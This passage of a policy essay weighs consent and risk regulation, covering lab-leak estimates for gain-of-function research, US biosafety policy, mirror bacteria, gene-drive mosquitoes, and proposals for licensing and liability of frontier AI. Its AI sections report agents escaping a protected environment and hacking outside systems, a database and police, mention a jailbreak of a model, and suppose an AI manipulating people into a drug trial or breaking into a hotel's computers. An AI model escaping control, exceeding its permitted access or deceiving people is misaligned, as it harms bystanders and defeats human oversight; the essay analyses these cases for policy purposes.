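- **The chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus.** American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
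- **The chance that the infection then spreads around the world.** Models of flu outbreaks suggested 5% to 60%.
- **The number of deaths in the resulting pandemic.** They used a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The higher figure is roughly what would happen if a third of the world caught a virus as deadly as H5N1.

Multiplying the first two figures gives a 0.01% to about 0.1% chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) quotes a summary that puts the expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The 2,000 figure combines the lowest death toll with the higher probability, and would be 200 with the lower probability.

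In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) started from the same data but allowed for the precautions at his own laboratory. Only experienced staff could enter. They worked in pairs when handling animals, kept the virus inside sealed cabinets, wore masks and protective suits, and were vaccinated against H5N1. He concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years.

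| Estimate | Average time between pandemics |
| --- | --- |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1,000 to 10,000 years for one laboratory |
| Gryphon Scientific | 1,000 to 50,000 years for all American work |
| Fouchier | 33 billion years for his laboratory |

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes an estimate that Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, made for the US government and multiplies it by eight to allow for deliberate misuse and for research in other countries. The result is a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% that research somewhere in the world leads to a pandemic.

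Fouchier's estimate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Nearly all of this gap comes from how much protection Fouchier credited to his safeguards. None of it comes from the number of deaths, because both estimates in the table concern only how often a pandemic would start. Six safeguards that each stopped nine infections in ten would together cut the risk by a factor of a million, but only if they failed independently, and one mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014 staff at the CDC accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory, where scientists discovered the error after their chickens died. Precautions chosen for a mild virus may all be inadequate if the sample also contains a dangerous one.

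Fouchier could fairly object that the average American laboratory was a poor guide to the risk at his. US laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens had reported no accidental infections with *viruses* between 2004 and 2010. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered with a standard statistical rule. If nobody has seen an event in *n* laboratory-years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% they had used. They added that laboratory workers had caught viruses in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

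The accident records therefore cannot confirm Fouchier's figure, which depends on a theory of how safeguards fail. They also do not show that his laboratory was as dangerous as the average one. But only extraordinary evidence could justify confidence that a laboratory would operate safely for longer than the age of the universe, and his list of precautions falls well short of that.

### What a regulator can do with both

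A regulator cannot settle the matter by deciding which estimate is more likely to be right. Suppose she is 99% sure of Fouchier's estimate and gives a 1% chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 200 expected deaths. She should still expect about two deaths per laboratory-year, and nearly all of that total comes from the estimate she thinks is probably wrong. If she uses their highest figure instead, she should expect 14,000.

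This reasoning could let anyone block research by publishing a frightening number, so the weight an estimate gets should depend on the evidence behind it. Lipsitch and Inglesby at least started from recorded infections. Regulators can also make laboratories produce better evidence, as the FDA does when it makes drug companies pay for trials. Before a laboratory started the most dangerous work, they could require it to report its near misses and let outsiders test its safeguards.

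Regulators can make some decisions without a precise estimate of risk. If two experiments would answer the same question and only one uses a virus that can spread between people, a regulator knows that the other is safer.

### Selgelid's criteria

The philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote his analysis for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research. He proposed judging a project by how well it meets eight criteria:

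- it addresses an important public health problem;
- its expected benefits outweigh its risks;
- no safer research would bring the same benefits, and the researchers have reduced the remaining risks;
- people could control the consequences of an accident;
- the benefits and burdens fall fairly;
- the decision reflects the values of the public and its attitude to risk;
- the decision rests on good evidence;
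- other countries have a part in making it.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. It is unclear whether the Zika panel's near-zero standard, which looks much simpler, applies to each person's risk or to the total across everyone. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures, one laboratory gives each person in the world about a 1-in-35-million chance of death per year, which most people would call near zero. It would also cause an expected 200 deaths a year, two million times the American limit on expected casualties for a rocket launch. On their highest figures, each person's chance of death is 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit of tolerable risk that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for the public.

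The two approaches can also differ on what they allow. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and a 1-in-100 chance of speeding up a vaccine that saves a million. On average, it would cause 100 deaths and prevent 10,000. The near-zero standard would forbid it if 100 expected deaths are too many. Selgelid's criteria could permit it if no safer experiment would do, and if the decision were fair and properly made.

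That is the better answer if the figures are right, but they are as doubtful here as they were for Zika. Selgelid's criteria set no upper limit on risk, and they do not settle what to do when a project meets six of them well and two badly. The rule that Shah, Fernandez Lynch and their colleagues later proposed for COVID-19 trials included a limit that no benefit could override, and pandemic research needs one even more. Selgelid's third criterion is the most useful in practice because it can rule out a dangerous experiment even when nobody agrees how dangerous it is.

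### American policy from 2014 to 2026

The US government has regulated this research mainly through its funding decisions. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily, as *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* notes. The pause protected people everywhere from the projects it stopped, but American officials alone decided to impose it. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) pointed out that there were no international rules on whether such research should go ahead.

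The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would now go through an extra review, in which a panel in the US health department would ask, among other things, whether a safer method would work equally well and whether the research was ethically justifiable. The department both funded the research and judged its danger to the public, and critics complained that the panel met in secret.

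In May 2024 the White House published a policy that covered many more pathogens than before. Researchers would identify risky projects, a committee at their institution would check them, and the department funding the research would review the most dangerous. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, the committees could expect to assess far more projects, and institutions would have to make their review processes public. The policy gave outsiders more information but still no vote on whether projects went ahead.

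The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no new applications for such work. In June, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for this research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest of its support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

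The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more contagious or reviving an extinct one, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The rule applies to any biological agent rather than to a fixed list. A new independent body must review projects that only *might* produce such an outcome, but the funding agency makes the final decision. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

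NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. However, the policy prohibits only federal funding, so a company that uses only its own money can continue. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must report risky projects they fund in other ways, but stopping all such work would require a new law. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes bills from early 2025 that would ban some federal grants or create an independent board to approve them.

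The ban also leaves more to judgement than its name suggests. Under a footnote, officials are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society, so a reviewer who trusts Fouchier's estimate could allow an experiment that a reviewer who trusts Lipsitch's would forbid. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

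Very few of the people exposed have any part in these decisions. The new policy only encourages institutions to put local residents on their committees, whereas the ethics board for a drug trial must have an outside member. The federal review body will have experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics, but it reserves no seats for ordinary citizens or other countries. On Steel's account of democratic permission, elected officials can speak for Americans but not for people abroad, though a strict American rule also protects them.

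Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. The NIH is separately rewriting its rules on everyday laboratory safety, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetically altered material to all biological hazards.

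### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a December 2024 warning in which 38 scientists urged researchers not to create such organisms unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of these scientists had earlier hoped to make mirror cells.

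Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in July 2026. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agreed. The new American policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but Huxiu reports that no government has yet outlawed the research and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

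There are no accident records from which to calculate the risk from mirror bacteria, but the decision is easier than the one about flu. The most promising use of mirror biology is in medicines, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, and chemists can make those molecules without making a living organism. Selgelid's third criterion therefore counts heavily against mirror bacteria. Some scientists reasonably fear that a ban would also hinder useful chemistry, but a law could prohibit the organisms and still allow the molecules. Voluntary restraint is less dependable because one laboratory that disagreed could go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

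### Gene-altered insects

Some companies and research groups release altered mosquitoes to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry disease. If the altered insects die out within a few generations, most of the people affected live near the release site and can be asked for their consent. The bioethicist Darryl Macer, quoted by Steel, wants the consent of "any person potentially affected". That would let one resident stop a project that all her neighbours wanted. Carolyn Neuhaus, also quoted by Steel, asks instead for the community's authorisation, since the release happens in people's back yards and on their children's playgrounds.

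Residents of the Florida Keys voted in 2016 on a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes. About 58% of voters in the county approved, but about 65% rejected it in Key Haven, the neighbourhood chosen for the trial. The vote was not binding, but the mosquito-control authority looked for another site, and the first releases took place elsewhere in the Keys in 2021. Both majorities had some claim to decide, and moving the trial largely satisfied both.

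Local agreement may not be enough. In 2019 the research project Target Malaria released sterile male mosquitoes in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, after residents had agreed. In August 2025 the national government ordered the project to stop work in the country. The village had a strong claim to decide for itself because sterile mosquitoes leave no descendants, but a gene drive would spread beyond the village, so neighbouring villages and countries would also have a claim.

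## AI harms to users and to everyone else

The organisers of a mosquito release can find the people who live nearby and ask for their consent, but an AI company can offer a new model to most of the world on the same day. The model may harm its users, people who have never heard of it, or everyone, if some leaders of AI companies are right.

### Four groups of people

An adult who asks a chatbot to plan his marathon training may ignore its warning about his bad knee and injure himself. An investor may let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, trade with her savings after learning that it sometimes makes expensive mistakes. Both are in much the same position as a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet. The company owes them an honest account of how its product can fail, but if they go ahead after receiving one, it is hard to see how the company has wronged them.

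The case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, is less clear. Nelson used ChatGPT for homework, then asked it about taking drugs safely. It refused at first (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). His parents allege that it later encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They claim that this combination, together with alcohol, killed him in May 2025 (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). A year later, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on grounds including negligence and strict liability. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It replied that the model involved is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care (Android Authority, *OpenAI faces grim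 lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*).

If the allegations against OpenAI are true, Nelson was trying to avoid harm and got dangerous advice. In that case, he was like the version of Feinberg's Mr Roe who mistakenly believes that the drug will not injure him. OpenAI might argue that Nelson, as an adult who chose to take drugs, accepted the risk. But he could accept the known dangers of kratom without accepting bad advice about what to mix with it, just as a rider who accepts that a horse may bolt has not accepted a rotten saddle strap. A general warning that a chatbot is not a doctor does little to correct a specific recommendation.

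Children have an even stronger claim to protection. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the case of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14 after forming an intense emotional bond with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge has allowed his mother's lawsuit against the company and Google to proceed.

Other victims never used the product. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment inside the company, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits against five AI companies, lists other incidents in which agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia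 police. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but news organisations had already reported them.

Such victims are hard to identify beforehand because an agent can reach almost any computer on the internet. Sometimes a company can narrow down who they might be. In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and limited access to a handful of partner companies. A limited release can give the makers of vulnerable software time to fix it before attackers get the same tool.

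Everyone would be at risk if somebody used a model to build a contagious biological weapon, or if people lost control of a much more capable system. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from an AI catastrophe.

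One model can endanger both its users and other people, so a single rule for the whole model will tend to be too strict about some of its risks or too lax about others.

### Drug approval as a model

The AI model Mythos had alarmed the White House, and in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release future models only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, this would reverse the administration's largely hands-off approach.

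Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and that one clause ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing. The version Trump signed on 2 June also ruled out compulsory licensing, and it cut the review to at most 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

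Ten days later the government restricted two models anyway, using export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable came back in July with tighter safeguards. OpenAI, meanwhile, delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House.

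In June, an article in the legal publication Lawfare described the fear that voluntary review "could harden into a de facto licensing regime". By October, another Lawfare article described the result as such a regime. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it.

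Even opponents of an "FDA for AI" might prefer one to this arrangement. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls it a "licensing system in disguise". He thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI, but points out that a regulator created by Congress would have to make technical findings, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what made Fable too dangerous in June or safe enough in July. Görgen makes a related criticism of the May draft, which would have had the National Security Agency test models in secret. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian body, and people can comment on its rules and challenge its decisions in court.

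Suppose Congress did create a proper approval system. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains what it would need. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, describes approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a regulator's veto. This works for drugs partly because:

- the product is a particular molecule, so evidence from many patients is about the same thing;
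- the regulator can identify the company responsible for it;
- doctors know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count how often it happens;
- companies cannot easily develop a drug or run a trial in secret.

AI meets these conditions less well. A customer can cheaply adapt a model after approval, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. An unreleased model could also do harm if thieves copied and used it, unlike a drug that is shelved after failing its trials. The worst accident may be one that nobody has imagined. Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which experts and AI systems invent detailed accounts of what could go wrong, much as armies use war games. He warns regulators against imposing the harshest rule merely because somebody can imagine a world-ending disaster.

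Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies also help the FDA by making it harder to sell an unapproved medicine. Even so, Carpenter cites research showing that after five years, companies had completed only 26 of 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008. The government's civilian centre for testing AI models had about 30 staff in May 2026.

Carpenter doesn't conclude that approval is impossible. Approval would be easier if only a few companies could afford to build the most capable models, and governments could begin by requiring those companies to register and to report accidents. That is sensible. A regulator could easily keep track of the five companies that the nonprofits sued, but it would be much harder to track everyone who adapts a model after its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

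Neil Chilson, a critic of AI licensing, emphasises the harm that delay can cause. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, he notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it. Experts estimate that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Chilson fears that delaying an AI model could be worse, because the same model might help to read scans, discover drugs and repair software. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while many models become obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups. He also thinks that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

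The comparison of timescales is misleading, because companies spend most of those 10 to 15 years discovering and testing a drug. A 30-day review of a finished model would be a much shorter delay. The objection about free speech is stronger against tests of a chatbot's opinions than against tests of whether an agent can break into a hospital's computers. But Chilson is right to count the harm from delay, since a patient whose disease goes undiagnosed while regulators review a model has not consented to that harm either.

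### When users gain and strangers lose

Drug approval is a reasonably good model for Nelson's case. A regulator could ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about mixing drugs, count the dangerous answers and weigh them against the good that accurate advice would do for the same users. The FDA usually makes this kind of judgement, where the patient who faces the danger also gets the benefit.

The approach fails if it ignores people who never use the product. Suppose 50 million people use a new model, and each gains $200 a year, net of any harm to them. Each year there is also a 1-in-100 chance that somebody will use the model for a cyberattack that does $2 trillion of damage, nearly all of it to people who don't use the model. Safeguards could cut that chance by 90%, but the model would then refuse some harmless requests, which would cost each user $20.

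| Per year | Users' gain | Expected loss to others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | $10 billion | $20 billion | −$10 billion |
| Safeguards | $9 billion | $2 billion | +$7 billion |

A regulator who considered only users would approve the model without safeguards, and so would users who cared only about their own interests. Fable's users faced a similar trade-off in July 2026, when the new safeguards limited what the model could do and switched them to a weaker model more often. They bore a small burden for the sake of strangers, as the Antwerp volunteers did when they spent 28 days in isolation.

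Many of the FDA's usual tools would not help when AI harms people other than its users. A warning label can't protect someone who never sees it, and a consent form wouldn't stop an attacker, who would be willing to sign it. The closest precedent is Opana ER, a painkiller that the FDA asked its maker to withdraw because people who injected it were spreading HIV.

Requiring approval before sale, as the FDA does for drugs, would come too late for some AI risks. A pill in a warehouse harms nobody, so the FDA can let a company manufacture a drug before deciding whether it may be sold. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company's platform from inside OpenAI, and a rule about sales alone would not cover what a developer does on its own computers. Volunteers in a Phase 1 drug trial also knowingly accept the risk that the drug is dangerous, whereas a test of an AI agent that goes wrong may harm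 people who knew nothing about it.

Amodei would rather copy the aviation regulator, the FAA. In June 2026 he compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He proposed that the most capable models go through technical testing, as aeroplanes do. The FAA's rules for rockets may be an even better guide, because they let passengers accept great danger while strictly limiting the danger to people on the ground. An AI regulator could likewise let users accept many risks to themselves. It could not yet set as precise a limit on the risk to everyone else, because engineers can estimate where debris will fall much better than anyone can estimate what a stolen model will do.

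### Making developers pay

Liability can also protect people who never use a product. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm their models caused.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, if a company runs all the standard safety tests and a criminal still uses its model for a huge scam, the victims will probably lose their case. A court is unlikely to ask whether it was reasonable to release a model that nobody fully understood.

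Strict liability has its own limit, because no company could pay for a great catastrophe. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages on top of compensation after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial and manipulates some into joining. If they suffer terrible side effects, the company responsible would pay for their injuries and for the much larger risk the incident revealed. The break-in by OpenAI's agents might be a real example.

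The idea works only if near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of damage and a company can pay at most $10 billion per incident. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, payments of $10 billion each would cover the full cost. With ten, they would cover only 1% of it. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need something like FDA approval as a backstop. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, a difficulty Soares's apocalypse insurance also faced.

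*An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, a bill introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly in January 2025, explicitly distinguishes users from other people. It would make developers of very large models strictly liable for injuries to a "non-user" if two conditions are met. First, the model must have done something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it. Second, neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the model's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill's sponsors explained that the victim in such a case can rarely recover damages from the user, who did nothing wrong, and would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

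A developer would have a defence if it could show either of these things:

- the model met the standard of care that applies to a person doing the same job;
- the model simply failed to do what the user expected, in a way that would not have been negligent or otherwise unlawful in a person.

If a user asks an agent to book a cheap hotel room and it breaks into the hotel's computers to change the price, the hotel could recover its losses from the developer. A patient could not recover damages from the developer if a model that helps doctors read scans missed a tumour that a competent radiologist would also have missed. These defences make the bill less strict than it first seems. Liability depends on how the model behaved, however careful the developer was, much as an employer must pay for an employee's carelessness even if it hired him carefully.

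Nelson's parents could not have relied on this bill, because he was a user. There is some justification for favouring non-users, because bystanders cannot choose the product, as Justice Peters argued in *Elmore*. But the bill does not define "non-user". A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would surely qualify, but a passenger might not. The bill also does not help a hospital that a criminal deliberately attacks with an AI model, because the user intended the harm. The hospital could sue the criminal, but the criminal may be abroad and have no money.

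The Senate version was still in committee in June 2025, when AI Frontiers published a guest commentary arguing that judges and state officials lack the expertise to apply such laws, and that different rules in every state would burden small companies. The first objection is stronger, since courts would have to decide how a reasonable person would do work that AI does differently from any person. The second is weak against this bill, which covers only developers that spend more than $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one.

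In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for any state to adopt. The bill treats victims the same whether or not they were users. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for any disaster that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of damage to property or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. They could not avoid liability by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly, and their terms of service could not take away anyone's right to sue.

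Deaths over a 12-month period could count towards the total. If one company's models gave fatal drug advice to 100 users in a year, their families could use the new law, but the family of a single victim would have to rely on existing law. Unlike Rhode Island's bill, this one has no exception for deliberate misuse, though a victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

Consent plays almost no part in the institute's bill. That is reasonable for large disasters, because someone who accepts a chatbot's terms to get help with emails has not consented to the risk of being killed by a cyberattack on the power grid. The bill's main weakness is that it does not require insurance, so a developer could still cause far more damage than it could pay for.

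### Who could stop a project

Liability gives nobody the power to refuse a risk beforehand. Several proposals from late 2026 would, but they give that power to different people.

On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a law on frontier AI, as reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Under these principles, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also block training or internal use, which drug-style approval of sales would not cover. Developers would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei argued that voluntary restraint isn't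 enough because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, an argument close to the unilateralist's curse.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful developers can change the odds of harm from AI, and that with the right choices the risks can become very small, though never zero. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with fixed odds. He is right that the danger depends on how companies act. But a company that reduces a risk still imposes the remaining risk on other people, and somebody has to decide when it is small enough. Under his plan, the government would decide this for each model. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

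An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives its threshold for blocking a model as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Next Web reported that the government would also have to show a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. Imminence could be hard to prove even for a very serious danger. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, but few judges would call the danger imminent.

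The nonprofits that sued in November asked a judge in San Francisco to immediately stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the next day that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

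The incidents in the complaint are good evidence that agents already harm strangers. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about a larger danger, but weaker evidence of how large it is. Even if the plaintiffs are right about both, one judge's order to stop is a poor substitute for a democratic decision, though legislators could later overrule it. An American court also cannot easily stop a laboratory in China.

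| Measure | Whose risk it mainly addresses | Who could refuse beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 order | The public | Nobody on paper; the White House in practice |
| Rhode Island bill | Individual non-users | Nobody |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Anyone harmed in a large disaster | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The public, above a threshold | A court, at the government's request |
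| Amodei's plan | The public | The government |
| November lawsuit | The public | A judge |

None of these would give people outside the United States a vote. Görgen observes that American standards will affect users in São Paulo, Mumbai and Lagos whom nobody consulted, and the same is true of people there who never use AI.

A veto also doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on controlling the models. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and argue that it must become central. Attacks and accidents do less damage to a resilient society, for example because its hospitals have patched their software and kept backups. In the example with 50 million users, halving the damage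 from a cyberattack would reduce the expected loss as much as halving the probability of the attack.

Resilience protects strangers no matter which company or country built the model, but it also tends to make the people in danger pay for their own protection. A hospital that buys better security because of somebody else's product is like the neighbours who had to pay to have a fumigated house sealed. Governments could pay instead, or tax AI companies to cover the cost. Anthropic (2026) also proposed public and private investment in resilience, alongside duties for developers, in a policy framework published in June. Backups and vaccines would be much less useful against a system that people could no longer control.

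### One model, several decisions

If a regulator had been responsible for Claude Fable's return in July 2026, it could have left some of the risks entirely to users. An adult programmer who knows that Fable makes mistakes might trust its code and lose a week's work, and an investor might follow its advice and lose money. Anthropic would need to be honest about the model's failings, but neither user should need the government's permission.

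The regulator should not have left a child, or somebody in Nelson's position, to rely on a warning in the terms of service. It could have required Anthropic to test how Fable answered questions about drugs and suicide, and to fix dangerous answers before release. Other people could still have used Fable for their work, because the company could have restricted those conversations or restricted users by age.

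A user cannot accept the risk of a cyberattack on a hospital's behalf. A public authority should therefore have decided how hard it must be for a criminal to get round Fable's safeguards, and published its reasons. Anthropic should also have been liable for attacks that its safeguards failed to prevent. Instead, Londoño reports, the company and the White House negotiated the model's return in private.

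If there was any serious chance that Fable could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic, Anthropic would have needed permission from a government entitled to speak for the people exposed, and preferably from several. That decision could not have waited until July, because by then Anthropic had already trained the model, used it and released it once.
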